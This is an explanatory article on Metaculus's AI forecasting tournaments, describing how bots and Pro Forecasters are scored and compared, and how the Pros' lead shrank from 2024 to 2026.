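# Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments: how bots compare with Pro Forecasters

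## How the tournaments are run

Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments measure how accurately computer programs predict real events, compared with skilled people answering the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the newest season, the people scored an average of 0.26 points per question higher than the programs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

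Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that publishes questions about future events, collects forecasts from its users and scores them once the outcome is known. The site has gathered more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions in twelve years, according to *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the home page of its AI benchmark.

A forecast on the site is a probability. One question from 2024 asked whether youth unemployment in China would be above 18% that August. The human team put the chance at 6% and the bots put it at 62%, and the rate was above 18%. Metaculus lists this question among the bots' biggest wins, so it isn't typical. A single question can't settle who forecasts better, since events with a 6% chance happen about one time in seventeen. Each tournament therefore has hundreds of questions.

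Each bot is a program that researches questions with language models and submits forecasts with no person involved. Metaculus pays ten Pro Forecasters, or Pros, to take part each season. It selects them for an excellent record on the platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly, so a bot that loses to the Pros may still beat most people. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for humans, a simple bot run by Metaculus ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, though it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

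Metaculus opened the series on 8 July 2024 under the name AI Benchmarking. It planned four quarterly contests with $120,000 in total prizes, according to its post *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. After the fourth contest, in Q2 2025, Metaculus moved to three longer seasons a year, and in February 2026 it renamed the benchmark FutureEval. FutureEval also includes a leaderboard for which Metaculus runs the major language models with one fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions.

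### From question to score

Every question has a title, some background, criteria set in advance for how it will resolve, and fine print. One question from Spring 2026 was about the average price of regular gasoline in the United States in April. Metaculus writes some questions for the contest and takes others from its main site. In the early seasons it also reworked existing questions and drew on easily checked statistics, such as the economic series in FRED, a public database of the US Federal Reserve system.

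In Q3 2024, Metaculus opened five to ten questions each morning at 10:30 Eastern time and kept them open for 24 hours. In Spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. While a question is open, a bot collects its text through Metaculus's API (the interface through which programs exchange data with the site), searches for news, queries one or more language models, and submits a forecast with a comment explaining its reasoning.

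Metaculus counts only the forecast standing when a question closes, and scores it after the question resolves. One question about gasoline prices, for example, resolved at $4.103 a gallon, based on figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions it opened in Spring 2026, so those were not scored. It also gives less weight to some bot-only questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated.

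The rules forbid a "human in the loop". A bot's maker may start it by hand each day but may not paste in a forecast, let a personal opinion on a question influence the bot, or adjust the bot after seeing its prediction on an open question. Metaculus can't observe this directly, so it relies on trust, the published comments and its right to inspect a bot's code. The schedule presumably also makes cheating harder to keep up, since a new question appears every two hours, including at night.

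All the questions in 2024 were binary, meaning they resolve Yes or No. A later binary question, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?", resolved Yes. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025, according to Wilson and Bash's results for that season. The gasoline question is numeric, so forecasters submit a curve that spreads probability over the possible prices. A multiple-choice question asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Forecasters divided 100% among four options, ranging from the warmest to outside the top ten, and the correct option was "second or third". In Spring 2026, 56% of the questions were binary, 31% numeric and 13% multiple-choice.

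### Why the questions are live and the human forecasts hidden

Metaculus runs its tournaments on questions that have not yet resolved, so that answers cannot leak to the bots. Testing on resolved questions would be far faster, but a language model may have seen the answers in its training data, and a search restricted to articles from before a given date can still return pages written later. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the answer works poorly. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven of its analyses, gives a cautionary example of a language model that narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd. An informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result.

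Metaculus also tries to prevent participants from copying forecasts. The community prediction, a recency-weighted median of all users' forecasts on a question, is very hard to beat. Metaculus calculated that the community prediction would have placed second in the Q4 2024 bot contest, so a bot that copied it would have finished near the top with no forecasting ability. Metaculus therefore hid it while those questions were open. The Pros forecast in a private tournament that the bots can't see, and in Spring 2026 the Pros couldn't see the bots' forecasts either.

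The Q3 2024 rules let bots use any publicly available forecast, whether on Metaculus or another platform. Of the 19 bot makers who completed the Q2 2025 survey, seven had their bots check similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. People can do the same, so this is fair, but some of a bot's accuracy may come from human forecasters.

### Metac Bots

Metaculus also enters its own deliberately simple bots, called Metac Bots. Each one runs an internet search, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt through its language model five times and submits a combination of the five forecasts. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually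 changes slowly.

The Metac Bots all use the same prompt, which has changed little since 2024, and Metaculus doesn't modify them during a season, so they serve as a baseline. If two of them differ only in the language model, a difference in their scores is evidence about the models or about how well the prompt suits each one. A maker whose bot can't beat the Metac Bot with the same model has gained nothing from the extra engineering.

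### How conditions differ for Pros and bots

The two sides answer identical questions, but not under identical conditions, and on balance the differences probably favour the Pros.

Pros had two days to forecast each question in Q2 2025 and three days in Spring 2026, while bots had two hours and then an hour and a half. Because bots read quickly, the Pros' extra time gives them less of an advantage than the difference in hours suggests. The timing also gives the bots a small advantage. In Spring 2026, their window came at the end of the Pros' window, so a bot searched the news in the last ninety minutes, while a Pro who had settled on a forecast two days earlier had to come back and revise it to account for later news.

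The Pros' ability to talk to each other probably matters more. They see each other's forecasts and can argue in the comments under each question, while the members of the bot team never confer and Metaculus combines their forecasts afterwards. After Q2 2025, Metaculus asked some Pros what had helped, and they rated learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's forecasting patterns above AI tools. Pros do have such tools, so the tournaments compare bots with people who have software to help them.

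Bot makers may change a bot mid-season, such as by switching to a newer language model or rewriting its prompts, as long as they don't test it on open or upcoming questions. These changes can help the bots over a four-month season. Pros also learn during a season, but they can't be replaced by better forecasters halfway through.

Bots have had an advantage on numeric questions because of how forecasts are entered. A bot submits its probability curve as a list of numbers, while a Pro has to shape one by clicking on a screen. When an outcome could only be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, some bot makers put all the probability into spikes on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasting. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" and rescores such questions in a format without the loophole when it finds them. *Spring AI Forecasting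 Benchmark is Starting* also announced a cap of 0.2 on the probability a bot may place on any one step of the curve, down from 0.59, to match what people can enter by hand.

Bots miss questions, sometimes because a model provider goes down or a reply comes back in the wrong format. In Spring 2026, one member of the bot team, Preseen-Chestnut, answered 71 of the 99 scored questions that both bots and Pros received, while every Pro answered at least 96.

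### The seven seasons

| Season | Dates | Bots | Questions | Shared with Pros | Prize pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | from 8 July 2024 | 55 | 250–500 planned | a subset | $30,000 |
| Q4 2024 | October–December 2024 | 44 | 250–500 planned | a subset | $30,000 |
| Q1 2025 | from 20 January 2025 | 45 | 424 | 100 (96 scored) | $30,000 |
| Q2 2025 | April–June 2025 | 96 | 348 | 96 (93 scored) | $30,000 |
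| Fall 2025 | to December 2025 | 134 | about 350 | no comparison published | $50,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 January–15 April 2026 | 173 | 327 (297 scored) | 100 (99 scored) | $50,000 |
| Summer 2026 | from 18 May 2026 | 274 | 300–500 planned | a subset | $50,000 |

The bot counts include Metac Bots, which account for part of the growth. They made up 11 of the 45 entries in Q1 2025, 42 of the 96 in Q2 2025 and 62 of the 173 in Spring 2026. Where both bots and Pros took part, Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from each week's batch, with some adjustment to spread out the Pros' schedule.

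Spring 2026 was the sixth tournament in the series, although Metaculus called it the "fifth tournament". That count is correct only if it excludes Fall 2025, which had 134 bots, 39 of whose makers answered Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*. Spring 2026 was the fifth season with a published comparison between bots and Pros. Summer 2026 brings the totals to seven tournaments and six comparisons.

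Metaculus does not seem to have explained why Fall 2025 has no comparison with Pros. It came closest in December 2025, when it announced that it planned to import most questions for the new, longer seasons from the main site to measure bots against the community prediction. That would make a separate panel of Pros less necessary, but the plan also applied to Spring 2026, when the Pros were back, so it can't be the whole explanation.

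### Prizes and who can win them

Each of the first four seasons paid out $30,000. The main tournament now offers $50,000 per season, with seasons starting in January, May and September. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions each. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions, which at first drew on public data such as stock prices and Google search trends. Metaculus expects somewhat noisier results from MiniBench but wants bot makers to be able to find out quickly whether a change to their bot helped. Three seasons and 26 MiniBench rounds total $176,000, close to the $175,000 a year advertised in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

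The rule for turning scores into money, in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, starts from the peer score, which measures a forecaster against everyone else on the same question, with zero as the average. Metaculus adds up a bot's peer scores over the season, counting zero for any question it skipped. A bot with a positive total *S* then receives

prize = pool × *S*² / (sum of the squares of all positive totals)

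and a bot with a negative total receives nothing. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, worked through an example with a $1,000 pool, 30 questions and five forecasters. The best averages +40 a question, totals 1,200 and wins $762. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway totals 600 and wins $190, a quarter as much for half the questions. A third averages +10 and gets $48, and the other two have negative totals and get nothing. (Metaculus has since stopped paying prizes under $50 and gives that money to higher scorers, so today the third would go home empty-handed too.)

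Squaring the total score gives bot makers a strong incentive to answer every question. It also means that good luck raises a bot's prize by more than equally bad luck lowers it, which could tempt a maker to gamble in a short contest. Metaculus accepts this because it considers honest probabilities to still be essentially the best strategy over enough independent questions.

In Q4 2024 the winning bot, pgodzinai, earned $9,658 and the runner-up, MWG, earned $4,477. Prizes were proportional to the square of a bot's total score, so a prize more than twice as large implies that pgodzinai's total was about 1.5 times MWG's. The next three bots received $3,930, $3,410 and $3,312, so the top five took about 83% of the pool.

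Metac Bots can't win money, and Metaculus's general competition rules also exclude its staff and their immediate families. Everyone else may enter one prize-eligible bot. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires makers to be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let someone from Metaculus inspect the code. Until mid-2025, only prize winners had to complete a survey about their methods. Since Fall 2025, every maker has had to complete it or lose eligibility for the following season's prizes.

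Running a bot on several hundred questions costs money, and AI companies cover much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated model credits since July 2024, Google has since joined them, and the news-search company AskNews provides searches. Cost still limits what makers build, though. In Q2 2025 few makers asked for credits for o3, then an expensive OpenAI model, but a Metac Bot running o3 came second out of 96. Before Summer 2026 Metaculus warned that it would probably ask makers to use fewer OpenAI credits, which ran out faster than the others. The bots that face the Pros therefore depend on their makers' budgets and choices, and may perform worse than the best bots that could be built with the available models.

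## How forecasts are scored and the two teams compared

The 0.26-point gap in Summer 2026 is an average of head-to-head scores, one for each question that both sides answered. Metaculus builds this score up from a simpler one, the logarithmic score or log score:

log score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A forecaster who gave 100% to the outcome that occurred scores 0. Lower probabilities get negative scores, such as −0.69 for 50% and −2.30 for 10%. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity if the event happened, so Metaculus only accepts binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

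Metaculus uses a logarithmic score so that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Using the probability itself as the score, so that 80% on the right answer earns 0.8, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with the roll of a die, where the chance of a six is about 17%. Under the simple rule, someone who forecasts 17% earns 0.72 on average and someone who forecasts 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score, the averages are −0.45 for 17%, −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%, and no forecast does better than the true probability. The log score also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

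The peer score compares forecasters with each other:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their peer scores are −46, +4 and +42, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. Forecasters can't change the others' log scores by changing their own forecasts, so they still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Subtracting the others' average log score also removes much of the effect of difficulty, since a hard question lowers everyone's log score. On the main site, the community prediction averages a peer score of 14.8, which Metaculus considers very good.

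An ordinary peer score is an average over the whole time a question is open. A spot peer score counts only the forecast standing at one moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes. The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with just two participants. For a question that resolves Yes:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the question resolves No, the formula uses the two probabilities of No instead. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

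For a multiple-choice question, the formula uses the probabilities the two sides gave the correct option. Numeric questions need an adjustment because a smooth curve gives every exact value a probability of zero. Metaculus instead uses the curve's height at the actual value, on a scale where a flat curve across the whole range has a height of about 1. It adds 0.01 to the height of every curve and limits peaks to about 35, which keeps the scores finite. When the actual value falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to values beyond that end of the range, as if it were a binary question.

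Differences between forecasts also seem to count half as much on numeric questions as on binary ones. Metaculus lists the best possible peer score as +691 on a binary question and +408 on a continuous one. The binary figure is 100 × ln(99.9/0.1), but the same formula for a continuous question, 100 × ln(35/0.01), gives 816, twice the listed figure. If head-to-head scores follow the same rule, as their definition implies, a bot whose curve is twice as high as the Pros' at the correct value earns 35 points, compared with 69 for giving the correct outcome of a binary question twice the Pros' probability.

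### Two questions from late 2024

One question in Q4 2024 was whether home prices in Virginia Beach, as measured by the property site Zillow, would be at least 4% higher in November than a year earlier. The bot team gave this a 20% chance, the Pros gave it 75%, and the answer was Yes. The score was 100 × ln(0.20/0.75), or −132.

Another question was whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company by market value at the end of the year. The bot forecast 3% and the Pros forecast 72%. The answer was No, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.97/0.28), or +124, one of its five best results of the season. But the bot's comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, while the Pros had the correct figure of about $3.6 trillion.

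If Nvidia had finished first, the same two forecasts would have scored −318. If the Pros' 72% was the true probability, the bot's forecast would lose by 194 points on average, and it won here because the less likely outcome happened. The two possible scores are 442 points apart, so in a season of about 100 equally weighted questions, this one result could change the average by more than 4 points.

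It is hard to picture what an average gap means in practice. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the results of the first season, offered a yardstick, which Metaculus recalculated for the Q4 2024 gap of −8.9. Imagine a series of questions whose true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and a rival says either 30% or 70% at random. The rival's expected score is

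100 × ½ × [ln(0.3/0.5) + ln(0.7/0.5)] ≈ −8.7

which matches Metaculus's figure apart from rounding. So a gap of about −9 is like being 20 percentage points off on every toss-up. If the true probability is 10%, it is like saying either 1.9% or 27%.

For toss-up questions, the same arithmetic shows that a gap of −20 corresponds to forecasts of 21% or 79%, and a gap of −1 to forecasts of 43% or 57%. The gap grows roughly with the square of the error, so even a small gap can mean errors of several percentage points. This conversion assumes that the better side is perfect. Pros also make errors, and the head-to-head score only measures how much worse the bots' errors are.

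### How the teams are formed

Metaculus combines the members' forecasts in the same way for both teams. On a binary question it takes the median, so one extreme forecast makes little difference. On a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which is called a normalised median. For example, three forecasters might divide their probability over three options as 60/30/10, 20/50/30 and 30/20/50. The median for each option is 30%, which makes 90% in total, so each option is rescaled to a third.

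On a numeric question, Metaculus averages the team members' probability curves. If half a team is confident that gasoline will cost $4.00 and the other half is confident that it will cost $4.20, the combined curve has a peak at each price and little probability at $4.10. When a member misses a question, Metaculus combines the other members' forecasts.

The Pro team includes all ten Pros. Since Q1 2025, the bot team has consisted of the ten bots with the highest total spot peer scores on the questions that the Pros did not receive, a method Metaculus likens to a qualification tournament. With 173 bots in Spring 2026, a few were bound to do very well by luck on any set of 99 questions, so choosing the team by scores on the questions shared with the Pros would have counted that luck as skill. Under the actual rule, cassi and jonahSingerbot missed the team that season despite finishing sixth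 and tenth overall, and laertes and nostreambot took their places.

This method may still give the bots a small advantage, because Metaculus picks them based on their performance during the season but has to pick the Pros beforehand, based on their past record.

In 2024, Metaculus ranked the bots by a cautious estimate of their average peer score (the bottom of its 95% interval), took the top ten, and tested teams of different sizes on the bot-only questions to find the size that scored best. In Q3, this gave Liptay a team of nine bots. In Q4, it selected only one bot, pgodzinai, which was then compared with the combined forecast of ten people. Its baseline score on the bot-only questions was 29.04, about 0.6 points above the 28.43 for the best two bots, while all ten together scored 26.27. On the baseline scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

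Metaculus later found an error in the Q3 calculation. The ten-bot team had actually been the best, though Metaculus says this doesn't materially change the result. Metaculus switched to the fixed top ten before it knew the Q1 2025 results. The switch makes the later seasons easier to compare with each other than with the two from 2024.

### Totals and weights

Metaculus ranks bots by their total score because a high average may come from a few lucky questions. In Spring 2026, futuresearch and winstonBot had averages good enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st because they answered only 51 and 137 questions. An excellent bot can therefore miss the team if it starts late or often breaks down.

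Since a skipped question counts as zero, a bot can in principle gain by skipping questions where it is likely to do worse than average. In Q2 2025, one maker told Metaculus about trying a similar strategy. The bot had been too inclined to predict Yes, so it stopped submitting binary forecasts above 50%. The maker later considered this a mistake because bots that answered those questions correctly pulled ahead.

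Metaculus gives correlated questions less weight. In Q3 2024, for example, it asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on 29 September, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. One number settled all three questions, so counting each fully would have given luck on that number too much influence. Since Q1 2025, every question shared with the Pros has counted fully. Metaculus found that the same ten bots would have qualified for the Spring 2026 team without the weights, with eighth and tenth place swapped.

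### What 100 questions can detect

Two equally accurate teams would almost never finish a season exactly level, so Metaculus uses a t-test to judge how easily chance could have produced the gap. The test compares the average head-to-head score with its standard error, which is the typical spread of scores across questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. If seasons like this one were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true long-run gap. When the whole interval is below zero, the Pros' lead is statistically significant.

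The test also gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the teams were equally accurate. A one-sided p-value counts only leads for the Pros, while a two-sided one counts leads in either direction and is about twice as large. For Q1 2025, Metaculus reported both, 0.0007 one-sided and 0.0014 two-sided. The published p-values for the two newest seasons aren't directly comparable, because the Spring 2026 figure (0.247) is one-sided and the Summer 2026 figure (0.935) is two-sided. The two-sided figure for Spring would be about 0.49.

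How small a gap can a season detect? Metaculus gives the interval for Q2 2025 as −28.63 to −11.41, or 8.61 points either side of the average, on 93 questions. For that many questions the interval extends 1.986 standard errors each way, so

standard error = 8.61 / 1.986 ≈ 4.34

spread per question = 4.34 × √93 ≈ 42

With the same spread and 100 questions, the standard error is 4.2 points, and a measured gap has to exceed about 8 points to be significant. If the true gap were 8 points, luck would push the measured gap below that threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the usual target when planning a study, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 12 points. A true gap of 4 points would produce a significant result in only about one season in six. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% reliability would take roughly 550 questions.

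A change between two seasons is even harder to detect, because both averages are uncertain. If both seasons had this spread, their true gaps would have to differ by about 17 points for the change to be detectable.

The spread varies by season, though. The Spring 2026 interval, −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions, implies a spread of only about 18 points, so a gap of about 5 points was reliably detectable that season. The spread was probably smaller because the two teams' forecasts were closer together, which keeps most head-to-head scores near zero. For Summer 2026, Wilson's reported p-value implies an interval of roughly 6 points either side of −0.26. The data are therefore compatible with a real lead of several points for either team, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the teams are equal.

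All these calculations treat the questions as independent, which is only approximately true of events in the same few months. The t-test also needs enough questions for the average score to have a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Metaculus gave no interval for the 21 numeric questions in Q2 2025 because there were too few of them and their scores failed a check for normality.

### Loopholes in numeric scoring

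Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. A bot that makes such a forecast gets no score on the question, so, as Metaculus acknowledges, it avoids a penalty that could have been hundreds of points. The website also prevents Pros from entering such forecasts. In Q2 2025 the prompt for the Metac Bots didn't mention the limits of the range, and some of them, especially those with weaker models, occasionally forecast outside it. These rejections probably have little effect on the comparison with Pros, since bots that often make this error are unlikely to qualify for the bot team.

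The spiked "porcupine" curves are potentially more serious, because strong bots can use them too. They work because the score depends on the height of the curve at the actual value. If an outcome must be a whole number, and the whole numbers take up a tenth of the range on which a bot draws its curve, the bot can make its curve ten times as high at those numbers by moving all its probability onto them. At half weight, that adds 100 × ln(10)/2, or about 115 points, to its score.

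Averaging the team's curves doesn't remove the advantage. If one bot in ten drew such spikes and the others had smooth curves of similar shape, the team's curve would be 1.9 times as high at the right value, which is worth about 32 points on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that adds about 0.3 points, more than the whole gap of 0.26 in Summer 2026.

Metaculus closes the loophole with a discrete format, which scores the probability given to the correct outcome, so forecasters gain nothing by leaving the space between whole numbers empty. The question about aircraft deliveries, for example, had 152 possible outcomes, which were the whole numbers from 0 to 150 and "more than 150".

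## The gap between bots and Pros, season by season

The Pro team has outscored the bot team in all six seasons for which Metaculus compared them. The Pros led by 9 to 20 points per question in the first four, but by only about 1 point or less in 2026.

| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value | Shared questions scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | about 0.04 | a subset |
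| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 | 96 (weighted) |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 | 96 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | below 0.0001 | 93 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | about 0.49 | 99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 | a subset |

The p-values for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 were converted from Metaculus's one-sided figures. The p-value for Q3 2024 was calculated from that season's interval, and the interval for Summer 2026 was calculated from that season's p-value.

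### How the Pros led in 2024

Every question in 2024 was binary, which makes it fairly easy to see where the Pros' lead came from. Good forecasters are calibrated, so events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. They also discriminate, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If a third of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 33% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely.

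Metaculus measures discrimination by subtracting the average forecast on questions that resolved No from the average on questions that resolved Yes. In Q3 2024, Liptay found a difference of 36 percentage points for the Pros and 21 for the bots. In Q4, the difference was 44 points for the Pros and 26 for pgodzinai, the only bot on the bot team. On average, pgodzinai gave a 50% chance to events that happened and 24% to events that didn't.

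Calibration was less of a problem. The bot team seemed underconfident in Q3, with probabilities too close to 50%, but in Q4 both sides were well calibrated. The Pros made bolder forecasts, and the outcomes justified them. The lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot pgodzinai. Metaculus thought the Pros were generally better at finding information, as with the wrong market value for Nvidia.

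On each of the bot's five worst questions in Q4, the bot gave the event a low probability, the Pros gave it a high one, and it happened. The worst was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would be higher than Anchorage's highest. The bot forecast 12% and the Pros 86%, and the bot lost 197 points. Metaculus calculated that if the bot's probabilities had been right, the chance of all five events happening would have been less than one in a thousand. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Metaculus picked the five questions after seeing the results. On each of the bot's five best questions, the Pros gave the event a probability between 62% and 91%, and it didn't happen. If the Pros' probabilities had been right, the chance of all five events failing to happen would have been only about one in 2,000.

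Bots also gave inconsistent answers to linked questions. In 2024 Metaculus often split a question with several possible answers into a set of Yes-or-No questions, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. In Q3 the bots' probabilities for such sets often added up to more than 150%. Phil Godzin, who made the bot pgodzinai, suspected that much of its success in Q4 came from forecasting related questions together.

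Metaculus published the Q4 results under the headline "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The measured gap had shrunk by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 7, and it doubled the next season. One reader objected in the comments that the summary should give the size of the gap instead of its statistical significance. Another had skimmed the statement that the Pros' lead wasn't significant and concluded that bots were almost as good as Pros, then realized that a study with a single question could have produced the same statement. An author replied for Metaculus and agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic".

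### Whether the gap widened in 2025

One suspect was the new question types introduced in Q1 2025, since the bots did very badly on multiple choice. This table gives the head-to-head score for each type, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Season | Binary | Numeric | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −8.7 (20) | −37.5 (24) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) | −32.9 (17) |
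| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | 3.47 (27) | −5.02 (9) |

In Q1 2025, multiple choice made up about a quarter of the shared questions and more than half of the bots' deficit. On binary questions alone, the scores for the first four seasons were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8. The new question types therefore account for nearly all of the drop from Q4 2024 to Q1 2025, and about half of the larger drop from Q4 2024 to Q2 2025.

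Technical failures may have contributed to the bots' weaker results. One bot maker told Metaculus after Q2 that about 30% of the bot's individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, usually because the language model's answer broke a formatting rule. These failures left the bot with fewer forecasts to combine.

The Pros may also have improved, since they had been working together for several seasons by then and had better AI tools for research. This is hard to test with the published scores. If practice had given the Pros a growing advantage, the gap on binary questions should have grown, but in Q1 it was about the same as in 2024. The Pros could still have improved if the bots were improving at the same pace.

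The third explanation is luck, and it can't be ruled out. Metaculus pointed out that the true gap might have been −15 throughout, and the published intervals support this. The average of the four scores, weighted by precision, is −14.9. If that had been the true gap in every season, the scores would vary at least this much by chance about three times in ten. The gap may not have widened at all, so there's no need to explain why it would have.

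Metaculus used its simple GPT-4o bot to gauge whether bots improved during that year. The bot kept nearly the same design while other makers moved to newer models. It ranked 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2. If it stayed equally good, the rest of the field must have improved.

The bot changed over time, however. OpenAI made small changes to GPT-4o, and Metaculus switched the bot's news source after Q3 and adjusted its prompt in Q1. Ranks are also a crude measure, because a bot that joins late starts with zero points, ahead of every bot with a negative total. Relative to the size of the field, the GPT-4o bot moved up slightly in Q2, from second-last to ahead of about one bot in seven. A similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, ranked less consistently, finishing 13th of 55, 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96.

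The bots as a group probably improved, mostly between Q3 2024 and Q1 2025. That is compatible with a steady gap if the Pros improved as well.

### The change by 2026

The next comparison was very different. Between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 the bot team's score rose by 18.8 points. The standard errors of the two seasons are 4.34 and 1.82, so

standard error of the change = √(4.34² + 1.82²) ≈ 4.7

and the rise is about four standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change that large roughly one time in 10,000. Q2 2025 was the bots' worst season, which could make it a flattering starting point, but the result holds without it. Measured from the average of the first four seasons, the rise is 13.7 points, or about 4.5 standard errors.

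The mix of question types explains little of the bots' improvement since Q2. If the bots had kept their Q2 scores on each type, the Spring mix would have given them an average of −18.7, only 1.3 points better than in Q2. They improved on all three types. Their lead on numeric questions is too small, and is based on too few questions, to mean much. Metaculus gives the number of these questions as 27 in one place and 21 in another.

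The questions don't seem to have been easier in Spring 2026 than in Q2 2025. Easier questions could also shrink the gap, since two sides that are both nearly certain of the right answer score close to zero against each other. But Metaculus drew the shared questions largely at random in both seasons. Before that, it had given the Pros questions that looked more uncertain than the rest in Q4 2024, and had picked questions by hand for variety in Q1 2025. In the bot tournament, 80% of the binary questions resolved No in Q2, compared with 67% in Spring, so a bot that leaned heavily towards No would have had a harder time in Spring.

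The bots probably did catch up between mid-2025 and early 2026, helped by newer language models and better scaffolding (the searches, prompts and checks built around a model). There is no published comparison for Fall 2025, so it's impossible to tell whether this happened gradually.

The change from Spring to Summer 2026 was only 1 point. Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 78% of the time. The Summer result confirms that the Spring result wasn't a fluke, but it isn't evidence of further progress.

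### Why this isn't a tie

A p-value of 0.935 doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the two sides are equal. A test on very few questions would usually give a non-significant p-value even if one side were better.

Combining the two 2026 seasons, again with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. So the Pros could still be ahead by 4 points, or the bots could be ahead by 2. On toss-up questions, a 4-point gap is like the difference between a perfect forecaster and one who is always 14 percentage points off. A Pro lead of 10 or 20 points, as in the earlier seasons, no longer fits the data.

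The Spring results also suggest that the Pros and bots forecast differently. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions. If each side were equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would occur in about one season in 100. The Pros' average lead was still only 1.25 points because many of the bots' wins were bigger.

This doesn't show that the Pros were better, because a forecaster can win most questions by being too bold. Suppose events have a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. The second gains about 4 points on the first in the 95% of cases where the event doesn't happen and loses 161 points in the rest, for an average loss of about 4 points per question. The Pros may have been somewhat overconfident, or they may have been right to be bold and had bad luck on a few questions. Calibration figures for the season would help show which.

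### Individual Pros against individual bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually by their total scores on the shared questions. Pros took all of the top ten places in Q1 and Q2 2025. In Spring 2026 they took nine. GreeneiBot2 came tenth and Preseen-Atlas eleventh, both ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in Summer 2026.

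The Pros' lead looks larger in this ranking than in the team scores. One reason is that an individual Pro's forecast, unlike a bot's, already reflects some of the team's knowledge. Missed questions also lowered the bots' rankings. Preseen-Chestnut came 15th on total score in Spring, though its average of 23.2 points would have put it fifth.

Luck has the opposite effect, since a few of the 274 bots in Summer were likely to finish above their true level. Metaculus therefore considers the team comparison more reliable. The individual rankings show the same overall trend, but the number of bots in the top ten rose from one in Spring to four in Summer, while the team scores showed no visible change. That rise could easily be luck, since the scores near the boundary were close. In Spring, only about 90 points separated ninth place from tenth over the whole season, less than the bot lost on the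 Virginia Beach question alone in 2024.

### Evidence from outside the tournaments

Other comparisons also put the best AI forecasters close to the best people in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's benchmark, and superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the models and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable. The caution about ties therefore applies to this result as well.

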